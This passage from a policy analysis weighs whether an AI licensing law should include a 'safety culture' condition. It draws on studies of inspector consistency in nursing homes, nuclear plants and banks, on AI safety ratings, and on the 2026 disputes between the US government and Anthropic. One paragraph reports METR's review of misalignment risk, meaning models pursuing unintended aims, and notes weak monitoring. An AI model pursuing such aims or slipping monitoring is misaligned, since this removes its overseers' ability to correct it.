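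These percentages leave out all the rules that both teams thought a home had met, so they are not comparable with the Australian ones. In the example of the 100 companies, the inspectors agreed on 88 per cent of companies, but both failed only a quarter of the companies that at least one of them failed. If the teams in the 20-home study had checked 500 rules at each home, they would have agreed on 96 per cent of their 10,000 pairs of ratings, which is higher than the Australian figure. Yet kappa would be only about 0.13 if both teams cited faults equally often. By comparison, 88 per cent agreement on a pass-or-fail standard that half of all homes meet would give a kappa of 0.76. So the American inspectors were probably much less consistent than the Australian ones, although the published percentages exaggerate the difference.

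The Braithwaites watched 103 inspections in the two countries to find out why. American inspectors could not keep hundreds of rules in mind, so they decided that something was wrong and then searched for a rule to cite. One team might record a problem under one rule, while another might record the same problem under three. An Australian team could discuss the evidence on all 31 standards and had to explain its ratings to the home's managers. These findings support the position of the NRC commissioners who voted in 2026 to replace narrow labels for the causes of faults with three broad ones.

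Inspectors can easily agree because they all overlook the same thing. The Australian system had this weakness, which also matters for AI. American inspectors watched nurses give out medicines and often found error rates of 10 per cent or more. Australian inspectors didn't do this on their first visit, so they agreed with each other and missed the errors. Inspectors at Davis-Besse also overlooked the same thing for years.

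An inspector at Larch would also lack the Australians' best source of evidence, the residents' own answers. Even if two teams never agree on what makes a home pleasant, they can agree on whether the residents like living there by asking them. Larch's inspectors could ask staff whether they feel able to object to a release, but nobody could tell them whether the company's habits would prevent a catastrophe. The study therefore gives good reason to think that inspectors could agree about how Larch treats its safety staff, but much less reason to think they would agree about whether Larch is dangerous.

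### Strict offices and lenient ones

The Australian study compared inspectors within the same state, and the Braithwaites suspected that inspectors from different states would agree less. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013) found large differences between the NRC's four regional offices, which apply the same rules to different plants. The table covers 2000 to 2012, except for formal issues, which start in 2001. "Cross-cutting" causes are broad ones, such as human performance, that the NRC uses to look for culture problems.

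| Region | Minor findings per reactor | Findings given a cross-cutting cause | Plants with a formal cross-cutting issue | Serious findings per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 96.8 | 61% | 71% | 2.1 |
| Southeast | 57.1 | 50% | 39% | 1.9 |
| Midwest | 131.2 | 57% | 94% | 3.9 |
| West | 153.6 | 66% | 86% | 2.2 |

The NRC's western office recorded nearly three times as many minor findings per reactor as its southeastern one. GAO found that inspection hours per reactor were fairly similar and that the western reactors were younger, which counts against two explanations NRC officials had suggested, more inspection time and older reactors. A better explanation is that companies with several plants, which can share lessons between them, owned 94 per cent of reactors in the Southeast but 24 per cent in the West. Some NRC officials, including inspectors in the western region, thought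 that the western office pursued small faults more aggressively.

The western office was also more likely to give a finding a cross-cutting cause, which is a judgement about culture, and this widened the gap. It recorded about 104 such findings per reactor, compared with about 32 in the Southeast. A plant's reputation for poor culture may therefore have depended partly on which region it was in.

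The two offices recorded almost the same number of serious findings. If western plants had been almost three times as bad, they should have had more of these findings too. NRC officials attributed the similar counts to the closer review that serious findings receive, since headquarters staff join the discussions and must approve any enforcement action. That is plausible, but serious faults may also be easier to recognise. The Midwest still had about twice as many serious findings as the Southeast. These counts don't measure agreement directly, because no two offices inspected the same plant.

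Banking provides that missing comparison. From the mid-1990s, many American banks with state charters alternated between state and federal examinations, usually 12 or 18 months apart. The schedule did not depend on how well the bank was doing. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used it to compare the grades that state and federal examiners gave the same 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. Each bank receives an overall grade from 1 (best) to 5, and separate grades for six areas, including management.

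Federal examiners gave overall grades that were worse by about 0.095 on average, as if they had marked one bank in ten a full grade lower. They made 62 per cent of all downgrades. The gap was largest for management, at 0.119, and smallest for liquidity, a bank's ability to meet its payments, at 0.057. Critics of a culture condition would expect this, because examiners have more discretion when grading managers than when grading a balance sheet. But even the management gap equals a full grade for only about one bank in eight.

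The study shows that one group of examiners was systematically tougher, but not how often any two examiners would disagree, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in an average. If the federal examiner was one point harsher on 20 banks in 100 and one point more lenient on another ten, the average gap would still be only 0.1, although the two had disagreed about 30 banks.

Banks failed more often in states whose examiners were more lenient than the federal ones, and a bank with a bigger gap between its state and federal grades was more likely to get into trouble later. Agarwal and colleagues think state officials were more lenient because they worried more about the local economy and had fewer resources. They found no sign that officials went easy on banks in the hope of getting jobs there. State regulators objected to some of the data and pointed out that two of the four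 researchers worked for the Federal Reserve, one of the federal regulators in the comparison.

These results suggest that the tougher examiners were often right to worry. But the results concern a bank's overall grade, so they do not show whether the management grade alone provides any information about a bank's future that its accounts do not.

A single AI regulator overseeing five developers could avoid most inconsistency between assessors by having one office make every decision. The FRONTIER Act's use of private verifiers would reintroduce it, because developers could hire the most lenient one.

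### What a culture survey predicted

Even perfect agreement about Larch's culture is useful only if culture is related to safety. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, tested that relationship at American nuclear plants. Two of them worked for the NRC and the third for the industry's own safety institute. In the summer of 2010, they surveyed staff at 63 of the country's 65 nuclear sites and received usable answers from 2,876 people. In the final questionnaire, people rated their agreement with 60 statements, such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals", on a seven-point scale.

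The researchers then compared each site's average score with its record in 2010 and in 2011. A correlation of −1 would mean that a better culture score always went with fewer problems, and 0 would mean no connection.

| Measure of performance | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety complaints made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36 |
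| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| Accidents to workers | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The 2011 column is the better test of whether the scores predict safety. Problems at a plant in spring 2010 might have demoralised staff before the survey, so the 2010 correlations could arise because trouble lowers the score. All the 2011 correlations point in the expected direction, and all those in the table except the one for accidents to workers were statistically significant.

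This is evidence that employees know something useful about their plant's future, but the effect is modest. A correlation of −0.30 means culture scores account for about 9 per cent of the variation between plants. Morrow and colleagues also did not check whether the survey added anything to a plant's existing record. If badly run plants tend to stay badly run, a regulator might have predicted a plant's performance in 2011 just as well from its shutdowns in 2010.

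Research in other industries has found similar results. Three reviews that Morrow and colleagues cite found correlations of 0.22 to 0.39 in size between workers' views of safety and accidents or injuries. Studies that follow companies over time have had mixed results. One found that workers' views predicted minor injuries over the next five months. Another found that they did not directly predict the next year's accidents, but did affect how safely people behaved, which in turn predicted accidents. A study of offshore oil and gas covered only 13 installations, too few to detect anything but a very strong effect.

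In the nuclear survey, the statements about a "questioning attitude", such as whether colleagues promptly report problems, were among the most useful. The statements about personal responsibility were nearly useless because almost everyone claimed to be responsible (the average was 6.5 out of 7). An AI regulator should therefore ask Larch's engineers what happened the last time a colleague objected to a release, rather than whether they care about safety.

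Morrow and colleagues point out that no agreed score separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one, so their results don't support refusing Larch a licence for scoring below a certain number. No plant's licence depended on the survey.

### Different verdicts on the same AI company

Outsiders already assess AI developers, though none has a regulator's powers. The best-known attempt is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades companies on matters such as risk assessment and governance. The institute campaigns for stronger controls on AI. For the December 2025 edition, the experts used published material and survey answers from five of the eight companies, according to Fortune (2025).

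Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the top three places in both editions. Below them, Meta rose from sixth to fourth between December and July, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Both companies may have changed that much in seven months, or the reviewers or their criteria may have changed instead. A company facing the loss of its licence would be entitled to know which explanation is correct.

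Small differences between the top scores may also mean little. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic's score as 2.66 and OpenAI's as 2.28. If eight reviewers had graded the companies and each letter grade was worth one point, one reviewer grading Anthropic three letters lower would have removed almost the whole gap. To calculate how well the reviewers agree, an outsider would need the grades each gave before they conferred.

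Assessors have reached conclusions about Anthropic that seem hard to reconcile. In July Anthropic ranked first in the index, with a C+. In October the evaluation group METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to be very dangerous. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In November the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The statement received over 1,000 signatures within a week.

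All three could be true. A company can be the best of a poor group, pose little danger today because its products are still limited, and be unsafe by the standard of what it plans to build. Max Tegmark, the president of the institute that publishes the index, signed the November statement without contradicting the index's ratings. The statement's organisers cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause development. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers had already said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned such promises. The assessors agreed that Anthropic had retreated from its commitments but judged the company by different standards.

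Congress could reduce this kind of disagreement by stating whether a developer must be better than its rivals, safe enough for its present models, or ready for the next ones. If a license requires only an "adequate" culture, assessors could apply any of these three standards.

Some of the disagreement arises because assessors have different facts. METR saw examples that the public version of Anthropic's report left out, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An assessor with only the published version could have given a higher grade in good faith. In the Australian nursing homes, about half of the disagreements arose because one side had found something the other had missed, and about half because the two sides interpreted a standard differently. A regulator can deal with disagreements over facts by giving every assessor the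 same access, which neither journalists nor the index's reviewers can demand.

### When most alarms are false

Even if inspectors' ratings are fairly accurate, most of the companies they fail may be sound. Suppose a regulator carries out 1,000 licence reviews, 50 of which concern a company with a dangerous culture, and its inspectors fail 80 per cent of the dangerous companies and 10 per cent of the sound ones. They would refuse 40 licences correctly and 95 mistakenly, so about 70 per cent of the refusals would be mistakes.

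These inspectors are much better than the nuclear survey. If the correlation is −0.30 and results follow a bell curve, a regulator that picked the tenth of plants with the worst culture scores would find only about a fifth of them in the worst tenth for performance a year later, compared with a tenth if it picked plants at random.

Refusals would be much more reliable if a separate team with the same accuracy had to confirm each one. The regulator would then refuse about 32 dangerous companies and 10 sound ones, so roughly three-quarters of its refusals would be right. However, 18 dangerous companies would keep their licences instead of 10. The calculation assumes that the two teams' errors are independent. If both teams read the same notes from an interview with a disgruntled employee, the second will often repeat the first one's error.

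Supporters of a culture condition can object that dangerous cultures may be common among companies racing to build the most powerful AI. If half of the 1,000 reviews concerned dangerous companies, the same inspectors would make 400 correct refusals and 50 mistaken ones, even without a second team. This reply is strong if the assumption is right, but nobody knows what share of developers has a dangerous culture. An inspector who assumes from the start that most do will probably find it easy to read Larch's file as evidence of one.

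### Five developers are too few to test a rating

With only five AI developers, comparing their ratings with later serious incidents cannot show whether the ratings predict safety. Suppose inspectors rate two companies as dangerous, and only those two later have an incident. There are ten ways to choose two companies from five, so an inspector who picked at random would have a one in ten chance of the same success. Scientists normally want that chance to be below one in 20, so even perfect predictions would not count as statistical evidence.

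Giving companies scores instead of simple verdicts would make it only slightly easier to test whether the ratings predict safety. With 63 nuclear sites, a correlation of about 0.25 is statistically significant at the usual threshold. With five companies, it would have to be about 0.88, far stronger than anything the nuclear survey found. A good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 would require about 85 companies. Five developers would take 17 years to produce 85 yearly results, and those results would not be independent, because a company's culture changes little from one year to the next. The technology would also have changed greatly over that time. If the regulator does its job, there should also be no catastrophes to test the ratings against.

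Smaller incidents are more common, but the number reported depends partly on how hard a company looks for them. The link between minor incidents and disasters is also uncertain, since worker accidents had the weakest connection with culture in the nuclear study.

An AI regulator therefore can't prove in advance that its culture ratings predict disaster, and should not claim that they do, but it can test whether its inspectors agree. Two teams could visit each developer and separately answer ten narrow questions, such as whether managers had overruled safety staff without giving reasons. That would produce 50 pairs of answers in the first year, enough for a rough estimate of kappa. As in Australia, the teams could then compare their evidence and hear the company's reply before settling on a rating. If they still disagreed about Larch, the regulator should not refuse its licence on that ground.

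## Whether such powers have been used for political ends

In August 2026 a federal judge found that US officials had used a security power to punish Anthropic, an AI developer, for what it said. A month later an appeals court found, on much the same facts, that they had not. The government had also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. No US law contains a safety culture condition, so neither dispute applied one, but both show how officials used open-ended power over a frontier AI developer. Broadcasting and banking provide a longer record of how officials apply criteria about as loose as "adequate safety culture".

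### A contract dispute becomes a security risk

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

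On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told all military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

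The Pentagon's reasons have some merit. A commander needs to know that a system will follow orders, and a supplier that trains its own limits into the system makes that less certain. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the appeals court's worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, makes a similar case. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but thinks the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

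However, this is mainly a reason to buy from someone else, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act also implied that Claude was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling its maker a danger. Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract, wrote the four-page risk assessment that called Anthropic hostile. Two days later, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, Calvert (2026) criticises officials for making flimsy security allegations against a business and attacking it on social media.

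In court, the Pentagon gave up its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in military use. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company, partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner" in the press. This argument was the closest either dispute came to a culture condition, because officials predicted how the company's leaders would behave from their attitude, and judged that attitude by their public remarks.

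### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth made the designation under two laws. Section 3252 lets him exclude a supplier to reduce the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation in California and the FASCSA one in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit).

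In California, Judge Rita Lin read Section 3252 as a law about covert attacks, not about suppliers that argue openly over contract terms. She reasoned that the statute's limits would mean nothing if Hegseth could apply it to any company he found too arrogant to trust. To assess his motives, she compared the official explanation with the social media posts, the years of praise for Claude and the friendly email, and concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly.

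Lin also found a violation of due process, because nobody had shown Anthropic the allegations or let it reply before the government acted. A warning might have changed the result, because Michael's assessment assumed that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, and the company could easily have shown that it had no access to models once the Pentagon had installed them. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which require an intelligence official to assess the risk. The law required Hegseth to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, and he never did.

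The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that "manipulate" refers to what a supplier does to its product, whatever the motive, so training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slower review of how each military system used Claude. It excused the lack of a prior hearing on the ground that the Pentagon needed to act quickly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court pointed to the war with Iran, which began within days. But Hegseth had given the Pentagon up to six months to stop using Claude, which weakens the claim that there was no time to ask Anthropic for a written reply.

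On free speech, the majority agreed that the Constitution protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but it found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the Pentagon had tolerated that advocacy for years, had signed a large contract despite it, and acted only when negotiations failed. Katsas also remarked that heated official rhetoric is rarely a sound basis for judging whether an action is lawful.

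The timeline explains well enough why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor, an order the government later conceded had no basis in statute. Lin was reviewing that order and the president's government-wide ban, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion from Pentagon work, which may explain some of their disagreement. They also differed on the burden of proof. After finding that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive, Lin required the government to prove that it would have done the same without that speech, while the D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech was the cause.

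Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant FASCSA to cover hostile or deceptive conduct. She did not address the question of retaliation. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's terms or risk being called a national security threat. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wonder whether a cloud company that cuts off customers who don't pay would now count as a risk. They also think the court treated Anthropic's doubts about the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy as if disagreement were itself a danger.

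The FASCSA designation stayed in force throughout the case. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it after weighing one company's financial losses against judicial interference in how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A week after Anthropic's victory in California, Michael announced that the company was still a designated risk, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported. He was right about FASCSA, because the California ruling left that designation in place.

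On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision by early December.

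### Ninety minutes to comply

On June 12, while both lawsuits were pending, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The company had about ninety minutes to comply. Export controls are supposed to restrict foreigners' access, but a company that can't check every user's nationality in that time has little choice but to cut everyone off, and Anthropic withdrew both models for Americans as well. The government lifted the controls on June 30, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Customers got the models back the next day, on terms the company and the government had negotiated privately.

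Officials described the order as a last resort, which may be true. The government lifted it after 18 days, which suggests it was not trying to destroy the company. It also held back a model from OpenAI, which had announced a Pentagon deal in February just as Anthropic lost its own. That suggests a general worry about powerful models. But the government only sent OpenAI a request, while it issued an order to Anthropic, which it had spent the spring calling an enemy. "Last resort" also implies that officials had tried something milder first, and outsiders cannot check this because the letter has never been published.

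The supply-chain laws at least required Hegseth to put his reasons in writing, and Lin relied heavily on the gaps in those reasons. The June order came with no public statement of reasons, and Anthropic had little chance of forcing the government to produce one because export decisions are exempt from most ordinary court review.

The government has since used an undisclosed framework for releasing new models. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it, and a lawsuit is seeking to obtain it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework is strict, sensible or fair.

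### Broadcasting in the "public interest"

The FCC has licensed broadcasters in the "public interest" since 1934, so several administrations have had a chance to misuse that standard. In the 1960s, Democrats organised complaints against right-wing radio stations under the fairness doctrine, an FCC policy that required balanced coverage of controversial issues. Bill Ruder, who had worked in President Kennedy's Commerce Department, later admitted that they had hoped to make such programmes too expensive to broadcast.

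In November 1969 Dean Burch, President Nixon's new FCC chairman, telephoned the television networks to ask for transcripts of their commentary on Nixon's Vietnam speech. In September 1972, while the Washington Post was investigating Watergate, Nixon predicted in a private conversation that the paper would have trouble renewing its television licences. Within a few months, rival groups that included some of his political allies challenged the licences of the Post's two Florida stations. Nobody has proved that the White House organised the challenges, and historians know about Nixon's prediction only because he taped the conversation.

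The FCC eventually renewed both licences. But Katharine Graham, the Post's publisher, recalled in her memoir that defending them cost over a million dollars and that the company lost more than half its market value. The stock market was also falling, so the challenges were probably only part of the cause.

The public interest standard has also done some good. WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, kept civil rights coverage off the air even though Black people made up nearly half the population it served. The FCC was willing to let the station keep broadcasting, but in 1969 a federal appeals court overruled the commission and opened the licence to other applicants. A narrow rule about filing dates and signal strength would not have covered WLBT's conduct.

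Brendan Carr, whom Trump made FCC chairman in January 2025, revived complaints against ABC, CBS and NBC stations that his predecessor had dismissed, but did not revive one against a Fox station. That July, Paramount, which owns CBS, paid $16 million to settle Trump's private lawsuit over the editing of an interview. About three weeks later the FCC approved Paramount's merger with Skydance, which had promised to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias. Carr denied any connection between the settlement and the approval.

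In September 2025 Carr suggested on a podcast that broadcasters could face FCC action over remarks the comedian Jimmy Kimmel had made after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Nexstar and Sinclair, two large owners of ABC affiliates, dropped Kimmel's show, and ABC suspended it within hours. Nexstar needed FCC approval for a merger at the time, though it said it had not spoken to the commission. After a public outcry, ABC brought Kimmel back within a week.

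Carr argues that broadcasters use public airwaves and owe the public something in return, and that local stations should be free to drop network programmes their viewers dislike. Both points are reasonable in general, but neither is a reason for a regulator to comment on Kimmel's monologue while his agency is considering a merger. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who disliked Kimmel's remarks, compared Carr's comments to a mobster's threat.

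The equal-time rule requires a station that gives airtime to one candidate to offer it to the others, with an exemption for genuine news. In January 2026 the FCC warned that talk-show interviews might not qualify for the exemption. The next month CBS did not broadcast Stephen Colbert's interview with a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. Colbert blamed the network's lawyers, and CBS said it had only given him legal guidance. The equal-time rule is much more precise than "public interest", so precise wording does not prevent this kind of pressure if officials can reinterpret an exception.

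The FCC did not take away a licence in any of these disputes between politicians and broadcasters. But a hint can be enough to sway a company that needs the regulator's goodwill for something else, and the company cannot appeal because there has been no decision.

### Banks and "reputation risk"

Bank examiners used to consider "reputation risk", the risk that bad publicity would make a bank lose customers or money. The idea is sensible, since a bank can fail if depositors lose confidence in it. But almost any unpopular customer poses some risk to a bank's reputation, and examiners give their views in confidential reports that neither the customer nor the public can read.

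Many Republicans believe that examiners used this power to make banks drop lawful businesses. In 2011 the deposit insurer, the FDIC, published a list of merchants it associated with higher risk, which included payday lenders and gun sellers alongside pyramid schemes. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014. The next year its inspector general found no evidence that the agency had used the list to target banks, although emails released by a House committee showed that some officials strongly disliked payday lending. In 2022 and 2023 the FDIC also privately asked some banks to pause their cryptocurrency business. Those letters mostly raised questions about safety and consumer protection, so they are better evidence of how secret bank supervision is than of how examiners used reputation risk.

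The best-documented accusation comes from New York. After a school shooting in Florida in 2018, Maria Vullo, the state's financial regulator, published letters urging banks and insurers to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the National Rifle Association (NRA) and similar groups. The NRA alleged that she had also privately offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. Vullo had a legitimate reason to investigate the NRA's insurance products, since some of them broke state law. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the NRA's allegations, if true, described unconstitutional coercion. An appeals court later ruled that Vullo was immune from the lawsuit, so no trial established what she had said.

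In March 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop considering reputation risk. The Federal Reserve followed in June. In October the Comptroller's office and the FDIC proposed a rule to make the change lasting. They argued that examiners couldn't measure reputation risk consistently and that serious threats to a bank show up in other ways, such as withdrawals or lawsuits.

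This is a good precedent for critics of a culture condition, but it has limits. Examiners can see deposits leaving when customers lose faith in a bank, whereas if Larch's managers stop listening to their safety staff, the first visible consequence might be a catastrophe. A regulator that stopped asking about culture would therefore lose more than the bank regulators did. The banking reform also replaced one loose phrase with another that an official could stretch. In August 2025 Trump ordered regulators to find and penalise banks that had engaged in "politicized or unlawful debanking".

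### How much of this is due to vague wording

| Episode | Test the official had to meet | Who acted | Reasons outsiders could read | What limited the official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 designation, 2026 | Risk that an "adversary" will subvert a system | One secretary | A four-page assessment, after Anthropic sued | A judge struck it down |
| FASCSA designation, 2026 | Risk that "any person" will manipulate a product | One secretary | A written finding | Nothing so far |
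| Export order, June 2026 | Not published | Commerce Department | None | Private negotiation |
| Washington Post licences, 1970s | Public interest | Several commissioners | A public proceeding | The FCC renewed both licences |
| Kimmel's show, 2025 | Public interest | A chairman speaking alone | None, because there was no decision | A public outcry |
| New York's letters about the NRA, 2018 | Reputation risk | One state official | Published letters, alongside alleged private threats | A lawsuit that took years |

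Hegseth's two designations are close to a natural experiment, because the same official acted against the same company at the same time for the same reasons, but under different statutes. Judge Lin's court stopped him under the more tightly worded Section 3252, while the D.C. Circuit, applying the more loosely worded statute, did not. The judges were different too, and they disagreed about speech and notice, which are constitutional questions that don't depend on either statute. Still, the D.C. Circuit accepted that Section 3252 was narrower and that Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive on Anthropic's part. Loose wording therefore seems to make an official's decision considerably harder to overturn.

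The wording of a law explains less about why officials act in the first place. Section 3252's tighter wording did not deter Hegseth. "Public interest" has meant much the same since 1934, yet many FCC chairmen have left the networks' politics alone. Secrecy, haste and the number of people who must agree seem to matter more when officials issue a formal order. Nixon would have needed several commissioners to vote against the Post at the end of a public proceeding, and he didn't get those votes. Hegseth announced his decision on social media and had the paperwork four days later.

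Vague wording matters most when officials make threats, because a regulator can always suggest that a company's conduct might not be in the public interest. A culture condition would let officials make the same kind of threat. Larch's renewal would be more like a broadcaster's than like the June export order, because it would be slow and regular and would depend on officials' continuing goodwill. A group of 38 people who work on AI told Lin that the government's treatment of Anthropic was already discouraging professional debate about the risks of frontier models.

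These episodes became famous because something went wrong, so they can't show how often officials misuse a loose criterion. The FCC has renewed thousands of licences with no sign of political pressure. But the record leaves out pressure that stayed secret, and Nixon's tapes suggest that some of it comes to light only when an official is careless.

### Commissioners whom the president can dismiss

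For most of the last century, Congress tried to keep politics out of such decisions by giving them to commissioners whom the president could dismiss only for good cause. The Supreme Court largely ended that option on June 29, 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission, and overruled a 1935 precedent that had allowed it.

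The Federal Reserve kept its independence (Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*). Chief Justice John Roberts acknowledged that some offices lack executive power, but his examples were the Federal Reserve and the courts, not ordinary regulators (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). An AI licensing commission would almost certainly count as an ordinary regulator, because deciding whether a company may operate is a typical executive act.

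Regulators were already losing their independence before the ruling. Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in June 2025, and Carr told senators that December that the FCC was not an independent agency. A commission is still better than a single official, because several people have to agree and those who disagree can publish their reasons, as Commissioner Crowell did when the nuclear commission narrowed its safety-culture labels. A president can now remove a commissioner whose votes he dislikes, but he has to do it publicly.

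A judge is the obvious person to decide whether Larch keeps its licence if Congress wants someone the president can't dismiss. *Slaughter* therefore strengthens the case for Anthropic's proposal that the government must persuade a court before blocking a model. It also weakens the case for any plan that relies on an expert agency to resist the White House.

### Separating the finding from the sanction

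Congress could also require one body to establish the facts about Larch and another to decide what to do about them. For example, the regulator might be allowed to refuse to renew the licence only if an outside assessor had found in writing that managers overruled their safety staff without a review. An official who merely disliked Larch's chief executive would then need the assessor's help to punish the company.

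The Pentagon's rules already required a version of this. An intelligence official was supposed to assess the risk, and two other officials were supposed to recommend a designation, before the secretary could decide. The system failed because Hegseth announced the result first and his subordinates supplied the reasons afterwards. All of them worked for him, and the official who wrote the assessment was negotiating with the company at the time. The missing steps helped Anthropic in California, where Lin counted them against the government. According to Anthropic's petition, the D.C. Circuit treated procedural failings as harmless because a fuller process would not have changed Hegseth's mind. On that reasoning, procedure gives a company the least protection from the officials who are most determined to punish it. A licensing statute should therefore make a refusal invalid unless the assessor's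 finding came first.

The assessor would also have to be independent of both the government and Larch. After *Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss an assessor who held federal office. A private assessor chosen and paid by Larch would have the same reason to be lenient as credit-rating agencies had before 2008. One solution is to assign assessors at random from an approved list and pay them from a levy on all developers. Officials could still influence assessors by controlling who is on the list, so Congress should require published reasons for removing anyone from it.

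Requiring a bad finding from an assessor before a licence can be refused does less to prevent favouritism, because the regulator can still ignore a bad finding about a friend. It would help to publish each finding and to require the regulator to explain in writing why it took no action. Larch could then compare its treatment with that of its rivals, which Anthropic and OpenAI cannot do now because the present framework is secret.

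An official who can't get the finding he wants under one law might use another, as the government did with export controls in June while its supply-chain designations were in court. A licensing law would need an exclusivity clause like the FRONTIER Act's, because its safeguards wouldn't protect a developer from officials acting under other laws.
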